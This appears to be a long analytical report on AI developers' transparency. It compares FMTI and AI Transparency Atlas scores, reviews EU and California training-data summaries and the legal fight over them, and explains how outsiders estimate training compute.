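No change in the scoring can explain these, because the companies disclosed the information about one flagship model but not about the next. OpenAI also disclosed less about how it handles misuse, which the table doesn't cover. Its system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems catch people who misuse the model, and when OpenAI warns, suspends or bans them. The system card for o3, the model scored in 2025, has far less on this.

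Some of these losses matter more than others. AI21 Labs also stopped publishing its estimate of carbon emissions, but that estimate had been "2 – 300" tonnes, a range too wide to be useful to most readers. Amazon's customers lost more, because a business that has built a product on a model needs to know how much warning it will get before the model changes.

Meta's fall seems to reflect a real decline in disclosure. It filed a report for both editions, but it published no technical report for Llama 4, whereas its Llama 2 report had described the kinds of content the model should refuse to produce. Mistral's 37-point fall is much harder to interpret. Between the two editions, Mistral stopped filing reports, its flagship went from an open-weights model to a closed one, and the index's questions changed. Readers can't tell from the score how much each change contributed.

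### What happens when somebody asks

The rise from 37 to 58 between the first two editions also came partly from a change in method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the year before, but the researchers asked companies to report on themselves instead of searching for the information. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 indicators. AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha each earned about half their points this way. Some of the new information was modest, such as statements from several companies that they had not used human labour to create training data. But several companies also disclosed their training compute for the first time.

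The week companies had to reply had a similar effect in 2025. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. Without the replies, the average score would have been about 31. Not all of the gain is new disclosure, since a company could also earn a point by explaining an answer the scorers had misread.

Companies that filed their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, and those that did not averaged 25. The comparison exaggerates the effect of filing, because companies that agree to fill in a long questionnaire are probably more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators covering information that is public by nature, such as terms of use and open weights, where filing a report makes no difference. Companies that filed averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The others got about three-quarters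 as many points on these indicators but less than half as many overall, which suggests that filing brings out information the public would not otherwise have. Most of this information concerns how companies build their models. For 59% of the upstream indicators, which cover that process, only companies that filed got the point.

Wan and colleagues also credit the index with progress on protecting model weights from theft, a subject on which Wang and colleagues had found no information from 11 of 16 companies. By the end of 2025, 8 of the 13 companies in the index described their security measures. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because only six companies appear in both and the index has one indicator on the subject where Wang and colleagues had three. Still, the eight include Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. This supports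 Wang and colleagues' view that the companies that disclosed nothing could say more.

A refusal to disclose can still inform readers. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30, sometimes with reasons. The answer for Anthropic on 27 indicators was that the information is "proprietary". None of these answers earns a point, but a company that calls a number proprietary more or less admits that it exists, which outsiders could not have learned if the company had given no answer.

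All of this depends on companies being willing to answer, and fewer are. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted (14 companies) agreed to file a report in 2024, but only 30% (seven) did in 2025. One company said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency is not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do.

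### Fourteen out of 100, or about 80%

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the documentation of 50 models in the same month and rated some companies very differently. They gave xAI, Anthropic and Meta about 80%. Their system searches the web for information on each item in a list. Three language models then label what it finds as detailed, only mentioned or absent, and the system uses the majority label. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

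Both teams relied on public documents for xAI, so its failure to file a report can't explain the gap between 14 and about 80. Much of the explanation lies in the weights:

| Section of the Atlas | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% |
| Critical risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | 20% |
| Basic details of the model | 15% |
| Training data | 15% |
| Intended use | 10% |
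| Inputs and outputs | 6% |
| Hardware, software and energy | 5% |
| Risk mitigations | 4% |

A developer could disclose nothing about its training data, hardware, software or energy use and still score 80% on the Atlas. In the index, that developer would lose most of the 34 upstream points. The Atlas also gives 11% of its score for information that almost any launch announcement contains, such as the developer's name, the version, the release date and whether the model accepts text or pictures.

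The two teams also looked at different xAI models. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, which got none of the ten points for risks and the safeguards against them. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the model card for the later Grok 4.1, which concentrates on refusals of harmful requests, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses, the subjects the Atlas weights most heavily. Better documentation of the later model may explain some of the difference between the teams' scores, but not all of it, because both teams reviewed Meta's Llama 4, and Meta still gets 31 from one and about 80% from the other.

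The scoring probably accounts for some of the rest. Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent to search for documents on the six companies that had not filed. On average, it found relevant information that the human team had overlooked on 13 indicators per company, which suggests that these documents are scattered. But it also returned passages that only seemed relevant, and people who knew the subject had to remove them. A language model might label xAI's privacy policy "mentioned" where a strict human scorer would reject it. Mamirov and colleagues tried their system on many types of model but do not report comparing its labels with those of human scorers.

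Other scorecards have produced different rankings. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark with 21 questions drawn from the EU AI Act, has two small Meta models tied for third place among 39, while *Silent Updates* (2026), which covers what companies disclose when they change a model after release, ranks Meta last of nine providers. The Atlas and index totals are not much use without the questions behind them. A customer who wants to know whether a company tests for dangerous abilities will learn more from the Atlas's priorities, while one who wants to know where the data came from will learn more from the index.

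### What a point leaves open

The index gives a company a point for answering a question, which doesn't establish that the answer is true. The scorers can see that IBM reported a cost of $10 million for its model and broke that figure down, but they have no access to IBM's accounts. Most of the information in companies' reports can't be checked by the public. Open weights are one exception, because anyone can confirm that they are available by downloading them.

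The index is also run from a Stanford institute that has partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the scores. They publish the reports, the scores and the reasons for the scores, so a sceptical reader can at least check how they treated IBM's answers.

A developer can earn points for true answers that tell the reader little. Under the 2025 rules, a developer that trains its model in another company's data centre can get the point for energy use by saying that it doesn't have the figure and naming the company that does. This is fair to the developer, but the reader still doesn't know how much energy the training took. The total scores are also a problem, because publishing terms of use counts for as much as publishing the amount of training data. All 13 companies have the point for terms of use, but none has the point for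 train-test overlap, so a researcher who needs to know whether a model was trained on the test questions gets no more help from IBM, which scored 95, than from xAI, which scored 14.

The scores also lag behind model releases, because the researchers chose each company's flagship as of May 2025 and published the scores in December. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. By December, all three companies had published documents for newer models, and a business choosing a supplier that month would have had to read those documents itself.

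## Training data: what the published summaries say

When companies decide for themselves what to publish, they publish little about training data. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues gave 13 companies an average of 31% of the points for how they acquired their data and 15% for the data's properties. The 12 indicators for acquisition include the five largest sources of each kind of data, what the developer paid for licensed data, and the instructions it gave to the people who wrote or labelled examples. The five indicators for properties cover the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether outsiders can access it, and whether they could recreate it themselves.

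IBM earned every point available to it, so the averages overstate the other companies' scores. The 15% average represents ten points across all 13 companies, and five of those went to IBM. The other twelve companies earned five of a possible 60 points, or 8%. On acquisition, they earned about a quarter of the points.

### Two laws

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act and California's AB 2013 take away part of developers' choice about what to publish.

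| | EU AI Act | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use, free or paid |
| Which models | New models since 2 August 2025; older ones by 2 August 2027 | Anything released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022 |
| What they publish | A summary that follows an official template | A "high-level summary" covering 12 items, in the developer's own words |
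| In force | Duty since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

The template comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which calls it a "common minimal baseline". It has three parts. In the first, providers identify the model and tick one of three size ranges for each kind of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so a model trained on 11 trillion tokens and one trained on 100 trillion fall in the same range. The second part covers data sources, including public datasets, private datasets, pages the provider's own crawlers collected, user data and synthetic data (material that other AI models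 generated). The third covers how the provider respects copyright holders' opt-outs and removes illegal content.

California's 12 items, which Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists in full, cover much of the same information. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of data points, the period of collection and the date of first use. They must also say whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. But Goodwin, a law firm, points out that the statute does not define how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. The statute also contains no enforcement provision. The state's attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law, according to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026). As of January 2026, the attorney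 general had issued no guidance and taken no action.

### What OpenAI wrote in the EU form

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) illustrates how a frontier developer fills in the template. OpenAI dated it 2 September 2026, one day before the model reached the EU market, so customers could read it before buying.

Some of the answers are informative. For example, users can learn from OpenAI's summary that the company trained on conversations from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding tool, unless the user had opted out. OpenAI also discloses that its own models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the synthetic data, and that experienced professionals created examples of office work.

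Other answers give much less detail. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages, but doesn't say which of the archive's many editions it used. It answered a yes-or-no question about licensing agreements with copyright holders by ticking "Other" and describing "broad partnerships", without naming a partner. For the most relevant domain names, it listed only kinds of site, including "community and general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals". For the latest date of collection, it wrote that it had collected some data no later than 6 August 2026, which leaves open whether it collected the rest afterwards.

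Most other providers have done no better. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reviewed the summaries it could find when enforcement began. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab reports that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version, and some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. The lab also objects to hedged wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a measure to filter out illegal content, because readers can't tell whether Microsoft used it.

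### Grading the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method the lab uses to grade summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the lab, and Gahntz works at Mozilla. The method divides the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider has given a contact address. Each answer gets 1 if sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, and the important questions carry more weight. Each question belongs to one of six qualities. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness grade combines accessibility and comprehension.

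One evaluator scored each of the first five documents, and the other reviewed those scores. They recorded no disagreement, but this is less reassuring than the 89% agreement in the FMTI, where two people scored independently. The evaluators also had no access to the training data of closed models, so even an A+ would not mean that anyone had confirmed the answers.

As of 2 December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, of which it has graded 64. These are some of the grades:

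| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Pleias, a small French company, and the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, publish far more about their training data than the much larger companies below them.

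Three of the 64 summaries get less than a C for transparency, but 27 get less than a C for usefulness. A provider can earn transparency points by filling in the form clearly and consistently, while the usefulness grade depends on whether a reader can find the document and use it. For example, a copyright holder can understand OpenAI's list of kinds of site and still not know whom to contact or what to ask for. In its notes in *Claude Opus 5*, AI Accountability Lab accepts the description of the crawlers in Anthropic's summary but finds too little detail about what they collected.

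Summaries can also be hard to find. The lab found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation. In *Recommendations* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz propose that the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, consider hosting all the summaries on one website.

The transparency grade can be higher or lower than the usefulness grade. Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 has an A+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, while Adobe's Firefly has a C+ for transparency and a B+ for usefulness.

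The top grades also need to be read with care, because the evaluators leave out questions that don't apply to a model. This is fair, but it means that some developers avoid the hardest part of the form. In the first round of grading, neither Apertus nor Hugging Face's SmolLM3 received a usefulness score for crawled data, presumably because their developers ran no crawlers of their own. Bria AI, which also did well, used only licensed data. Apertus and SmolLM3 both got full marks for the usefulness of their disclosures about public datasets, which shows that a developer can name its datasets properly, but not how a company with a huge crawler of its own would manage a list of domains.

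The lab also lists 46 models for which it found no summary but which, in its preliminary view, should have one. Google has 14 of them, Anthropic six and OpenAI four, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Some may not need a separate document, since one summary can cover closely related models. Despite having the two highest FMTI scores in 2025, IBM and Writer appear only on this list, IBM with four models and Writer with two. IBM may have published summaries that the lab overlooked. If it hasn't, it has yet to fill in the form the law requires, even though it told Stanford more about its data than any other company did.

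The threat of fines seems to have led developers to publish summaries. In January 2026, five months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. The lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by December. New models and better searching explain part of the increase. But OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement started, which suggests that OpenAI was responding to enforcement more than to the duty itself.

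In the EU, the enforcement gap that Shen and colleagues describe has narrowed on whether developers publish a summary, but not yet on what the summary contains. The AI Office is looking into compliance, according to a Euractiv report that the lab cites. It could still decide that developers must list domain names, not just kinds of site.

### The California statements

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems together in five short paragraphs. Most of it is unsurprising. OpenAI uses public data, data from partners, user data and synthetic data, and some of it "may be protected by copyright". The new information is that OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021.

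A reader who compares these dates can't tell when OpenAI's data collection began. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, after training it on a large collection of web text, so "systems" presumably means only those that the California law covers. The EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives March 2013 as the approximate start of its crawled data, two years before OpenAI existed. The oldest pages may have come from someone else's archive, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in either document.

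Anthropic's statement is longer and addresses the law's items one by one. Goodwin notes that Anthropic mentions a general-purpose web crawler, calls its approach to public content "standard industry practice", and describes tools for obscuring sensitive data. But the Claude 4 system card had already described the same kinds of sources.

On several items, Anthropic gives less than the law seems to require. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, goes through them:

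- **Amount of data.** Anthropic writes of "billions of tokens". Johnston thinks this is too low by a factor of at least 10,000, and notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024.
- **Period of collection.** Anthropic refers readers to its system cards, but Johnston did not find the period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, its newest public model when he wrote.
- **Date of first use.** Johnston found none in either document.
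- **Consumer information.** Anthropic writes that the data may include it to the extent that it is present in the sources, which is true of any dataset.

Johnston suspects that Claude wrote the statement, because an AI-text detector classified all of it as machine-written. He still thinks it may be better than the statements from Anthropic's peers.

Anthropic gave at least one better answer when it filled in the EU form. Its summary for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026) names its crawler, ClaudeBot, and gives the collection period as March 2024 to July 2026. A company can leave dates out of a general description of its data, but the omission is obvious when the form has a field for "period of data collection".

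### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Its main argument concerns trade secrets. The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and xAI argues that its knowledge of its own datasets is property that publication would destroy. As Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports, the company told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection and is also too vague.

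Sokhansanj points out a weakness in this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published statements without any apparent harm to their secrets. If California accepts those statements, xAI will probably have to show why it, unlike its competitors, cannot comply without revealing something valuable. This is awkward for the law's supporters, because the vagueness that makes the statements nearly useless to readers also helps defend the law in court. xAI's claim would be stronger if the attorney general demanded real detail. It is also somewhat stronger because the law reaches back to models released in 2022, before developers knew they would have to publish anything.

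xAI also claims that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Courts generally let governments require companies to publish purely factual and uncontroversial information. xAI wants to confine that rule to cases such as misleading advertising, and Sokhansanj warns that this could endanger disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. Meanwhile, xAI has published a California statement of its own and several EU summaries. The lab gave the one for Grok 4.5 a C for usefulness, which is better than the D+ it gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

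In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026), he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed that month, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* records; CAIDP is a policy group that supports the law. The appeal judges heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that they appeared sceptical of xAI's arguments and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

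### Did OpenAI use my website?

The EU summary contains three leads for someone who has run a website about regional cooking since 2012 and wants to know whether OpenAI used the site's pages to train GPT-6 Astra.

The first is Common Crawl. Its editions are public, and she can look up her web address in each of them. But she doesn't know which editions OpenAI used. Even if she finds her pages in all of them, OpenAI may have removed them when it filtered the data and deleted duplicates before training.

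Her server's logs are more promising, because OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and she can search for its visits. A visit would show that OpenAI fetched a page, but not that it kept the page for training. If she has deleted her old logs, she can't rule out earlier visits. She can also use the crawler's name to block it in robots.txt, the file where site owners state which crawlers may visit. That helps only with future visits, and it doesn't affect copies of her recipes on other people's sites.

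The remaining field is for domain names, but OpenAI filled it with types of site. Her site might count as "general-interest", but so might millions of others. A list of actual domains would probably not have helped her either, because the field covers only the most relevant domains and hers is small. She can conclude that OpenAI may well have used her pages, but she probably suspected that already.

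Shen and colleagues divide their two kinds of transparency, documentation and access, into five levels, which explain why she gets no further.

| Level | What the developer provides | What she would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the dataset, such as its size, sources and filtering | OpenAI used web pages |
| 1b | Information about the supply chain, such as collection, licences and pay | Which crawler collected pages, and when |
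| 2a | A yes or no about a particular document | Whether a given page is in the data |
| 2b | Part of the data | Whether her pages are in that part |
| 2c | All of the data | Which of her pages OpenAI used |

A copyright holder needs disclosure of at least level 2a to find out whether a company used her work, but the EU template and AB 2013 stop at levels 1a and 1b. The AI Act's recitals give helping people to exercise and enforce their rights as a reason for the summary, yet she will struggle to enforce hers without that information. Shen and colleagues call this kind of mismatch a specification gap, the difference between the goal of a transparency rule and the disclosures needed to reach it.

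She can't settle the matter by questioning the model either, because a model may never repeat a text from its training data. Even if GPT-6 Astra does repeat her recipe for plum dumplings, it may have learned the recipe from someone else's copy of her page. For statements about the supply chain, Shen and colleagues suggest that data workers, vendors and consumers who know a statement is false may have to push for it to be checked.

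A yes-or-no answer works best for long, distinctive texts, because a short passage may appear in many places. If OpenAI told her "no", she could not verify the answer without being able to search the whole dataset.

A more exact description would sometimes be enough. If a developer names a public dataset and its version, even in one line of documentation, she can search the dataset herself, with nearly the same access as level 2c. But she still wouldn't know what the developer filtered out. This is one reason developers of fully open models, who publish their data with the model, can answer her much better than OpenAI can with a summary.

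Companies have not been forthcoming when asked directly about their training data. Researchers at UCLA and USC sent requests for personal data to several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and asked about training data. None of the responses addressed that question, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that he pointed instead to the company's growing cooperation with copyright holders, such as its contract with the Associated Press.

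### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Developers publicly justify saying so little mainly by citing competition. Choosing, cleaning and combining data takes a lot of money and experimentation, and Goodwin compares the result to a "secret recipe". A rival who knew how it was done could copy it without paying for the failed experiments.

This is a good reason to withhold the proportions and the filtering. It is a weaker reason not to identify a well-known public dataset precisely, since competitors can already download every edition of Common Crawl, and a weaker one still for refusing to answer the cook's question about her own website. A competitor could learn almost nothing about a dataset of trillions of tokens from one yes-or-no answer, but could learn a lot from millions of them, so a developer would have to limit the number of questions.

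The developers that disclose more don't show whether disclosure would hurt a frontier company that mainly sells access to its models, because no such company has yet published a detailed list of its training data. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative aren't trying to outsell OpenAI and may have little to lose. Nvidia is a giant company with strong reasons to guard its secrets, and its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models have a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. But it mainly sells chips, so it gains when other companies learn to train models. IBM told Stanford's researchers the most about how it built its model, and it sells to businesses that want that information.

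Fear of copyright suits explains the pattern at least as well. Bria AI, which used only licensed data for Bria 3.2, has much less to fear, and its summary received an A+ for usefulness. Developers don't publicly give this motive, but it would explain why they are reluctant to answer even single questions, when the answers would hardly reveal a trade secret.

The comparison also shows how low the standard is. Inkling, an open-weights model from the American company Thinking Machines, has a C+ for both transparency and usefulness, which puts it ahead of most frontier developers. When the model came out in July, the programmer Simon Willison read the company's linked training-data documentation and found "almost nothing of interest in it" (Willison, 2026).

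### What came out in Bartz v. Anthropic

Outsiders have learned much more about one company's training data from a lawsuit than from published summaries. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. The company had to hand over internal records, and its staff had to answer questions under oath. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from three online collections, Books3, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It had later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that training on books could be lawful fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion.

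Almost none of this appears in Anthropic's California statement, where the company writes only that its data "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights". Johnston thinks the omission misleads readers. His case is strongest on the scanned books. Anthropic describes data from the web and from commercial arrangements with third parties, and books that a company buys and scans itself don't fit clearly in either category. The case is less clear for the pirated copies. According to press reports, Anthropic said when it settled that it had not used them in any publicly released model. If so, AB 2013 may not have required the company to mention them, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim.

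The settlement's administrators also put a searchable list of roughly half a million books online so that authors could find out whether they were entitled to money. Neither law gives authors a way to look up individual titles like this, which is close to level 2a. However, the results concern the pirated files Anthropic downloaded in 2021 and 2022, not the data behind a particular version of Claude, and they became available years after the downloads. A missing title doesn't prove that Anthropic never had a copy, because the list leaves out books whose publishers did not register the copyright in the United States in time.

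## Training compute: published figures and outside estimates

Training compute ought to be easier to disclose than training data because it can be stated as a single number, but most frontier developers don't publish it. Outsiders have several reasons to want this figure.

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models need the strictest rules. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶. A regulator who underestimates how many models will exceed such a threshold may end up with too few staff, or with rules that burden too many companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (90% intervals). Ranges this wide make planning hard. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks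 the resources behind AI models, makes similar projections for notable models only. It notes that its counts are probably too low as a threshold falls behind the frontier, partly because developers are less likely to document smaller models publicly.

Forecasters also want to know how much compute was used to train each model. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centre investment, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a bet that computing power will remain important. Nobody can test that bet without training compute figures. These figures also give a rough idea of how much electricity a training run used and what it cost.

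### Two ways to calculate it

An outsider can start from the model or from the chips. The first method multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. About two are needed to make the model's prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta may have used the same formula, so the match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't independently verify the token count.

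Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. Palmyra X5, made by the business software company Writer, has 456 billion parameters but uses about 50 billion per token. According to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company used the smaller number and got 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP from 4 trillion tokens. Someone who knew only the total parameter count would get 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is about nine times the company's figure and just over the EU's threshold.

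The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. According to Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, large training runs typically reach 30–50%. When a developer doesn't report the rate, Epoch uses one from comparable models of the same period.

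IBM disclosed enough about its Granite 3.0 8B model to try both methods. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists 8 billion parameters, 12 trillion tokens, 832,102 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and a measured speed of 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per chip-hour. Multiplying the last two gives IBM's published figure, 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP. The table shows how close an outsider would have come with less information. It assumes an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the usual figure for 16-bit arithmetic.

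| What the outsider knows | Estimate (FLOP) | Compared with IBM's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 5.8 × 10²³ | 2% too high |
| Chip-hours, assuming 30–50% utilisation | 0.9–1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 to 2.6 times too high |
| 768 chips for 120 days, assuming 30–50% utilisation | 2.4–3.9 × 10²⁴ | 4 to 7 times too high |

The estimate in the second row is wrong because IBM's chips ran at only about 19% of peak speed, well below the typical range. The third row also overstates the chip-hours. Running 768 chips for 120 days would take 2.2 million chip-hours, and IBM reports well under half of that. IBM doesn't explain the difference, but the run may have had long pauses or used fewer chips for part of the time. An analyst working from a press release about the size of a cluster usually has only as much information as the third row uses, or less.

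### When the inputs are missing

OpenAI has published neither a parameter count nor a token count for its recent flagship models, so an outsider has to guess both. Suppose she guesses that a closed model uses 100 to 400 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 10 to 40 trillion tokens. Each range spans only a factor of four, but the first formula then gives anything from 6 × 10²⁴ to 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 16-fold range that includes the EU's threshold.

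Epoch AI estimates training compute for closed models and grades its confidence in each estimate. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ and marks the estimate "Low-precision". Epoch inferred the number from the model's benchmark scores, assuming that models with similar scores probably took similar amounts of compute. If the estimate is too high by a factor of two, Claude 3 Opus falls below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the confidence grades in its main database have represented 90% confidence intervals since June 2024, so readers can see how far off Epoch thinks an estimate might be.

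Inferring compute from scores works only if better models take more compute, and GPT-5 seems to have broken that pattern. Each previous whole-numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year.

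The argument depends on the difference between pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training, which refines it afterwards. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason step by step that made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. In Epoch's example, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million.

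OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training a larger model takes more experiments and more specially made data, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

This account is plausible, but much of it is reasoning about what a company under pressure would sensibly do, and Epoch had no count of GPT-5's parameters or tokens. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data. Even the cost of GPT-4.5 is uncertain, since the article uses about $200 million in its illustration, but the suggested figure in a footnote is slightly under $500 million. The ranking of the two models is more reliable than the estimates for either, because it would hold even if both were off by a good deal. But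 it might change if training compute were defined differently. Epoch asks whether the count should include a larger model's compute if that model wrote some of GPT-5's training data.

Even with a correct ranking, a reader who saw only the fall in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was cutting back. Epoch's estimate covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch's reading of press reports. Most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than to final runs or to serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

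Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but there still seems to be no published figure to test the prediction. No other closed frontier model of 2026 appears to have a well-supported public estimate either, although the database in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* covers more than 3,700 models and was updated that November. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates the computing capacity available to each of five frontier developers. These estimates help show how fast a company is growing, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether a particular model crossed a threshold, because a company divides its chips between research, training and customers.

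### What developers disclosed to the FMTI

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index has nine indicators on compute, covering the amount used, the hardware, the duration, who supplied it, how the company divided it between teams, and the energy, carbon and water involved. Wan and colleagues gave these scores:

| Points out of 9 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 | IBM, Writer |
| 4 | DeepSeek |
| 2 | AI21 Labs, Meta |
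| 1 | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0 | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

The average is 26%, or 12% without IBM and Writer. Most of the remaining points are for naming the compute provider. All nine companies that scored any points received this one, and Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI received no others. Amazon and Google are two of the world's largest providers of computing power, so their answers can't have told many readers anything new.

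Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in the final training run. AI21 Labs did so in 2024 but then stopped. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed the size of their models and training data, so anyone can estimate their compute with the first formula. All three release open weights, which reveal the parameter count anyway. Outsiders know neither the model size nor the training data size for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The legal thresholds are meant for the models thought to have used the most compute, and Wan and colleagues point out that the developers of these models, as identified by Epoch's estimates, disclose the least about it.

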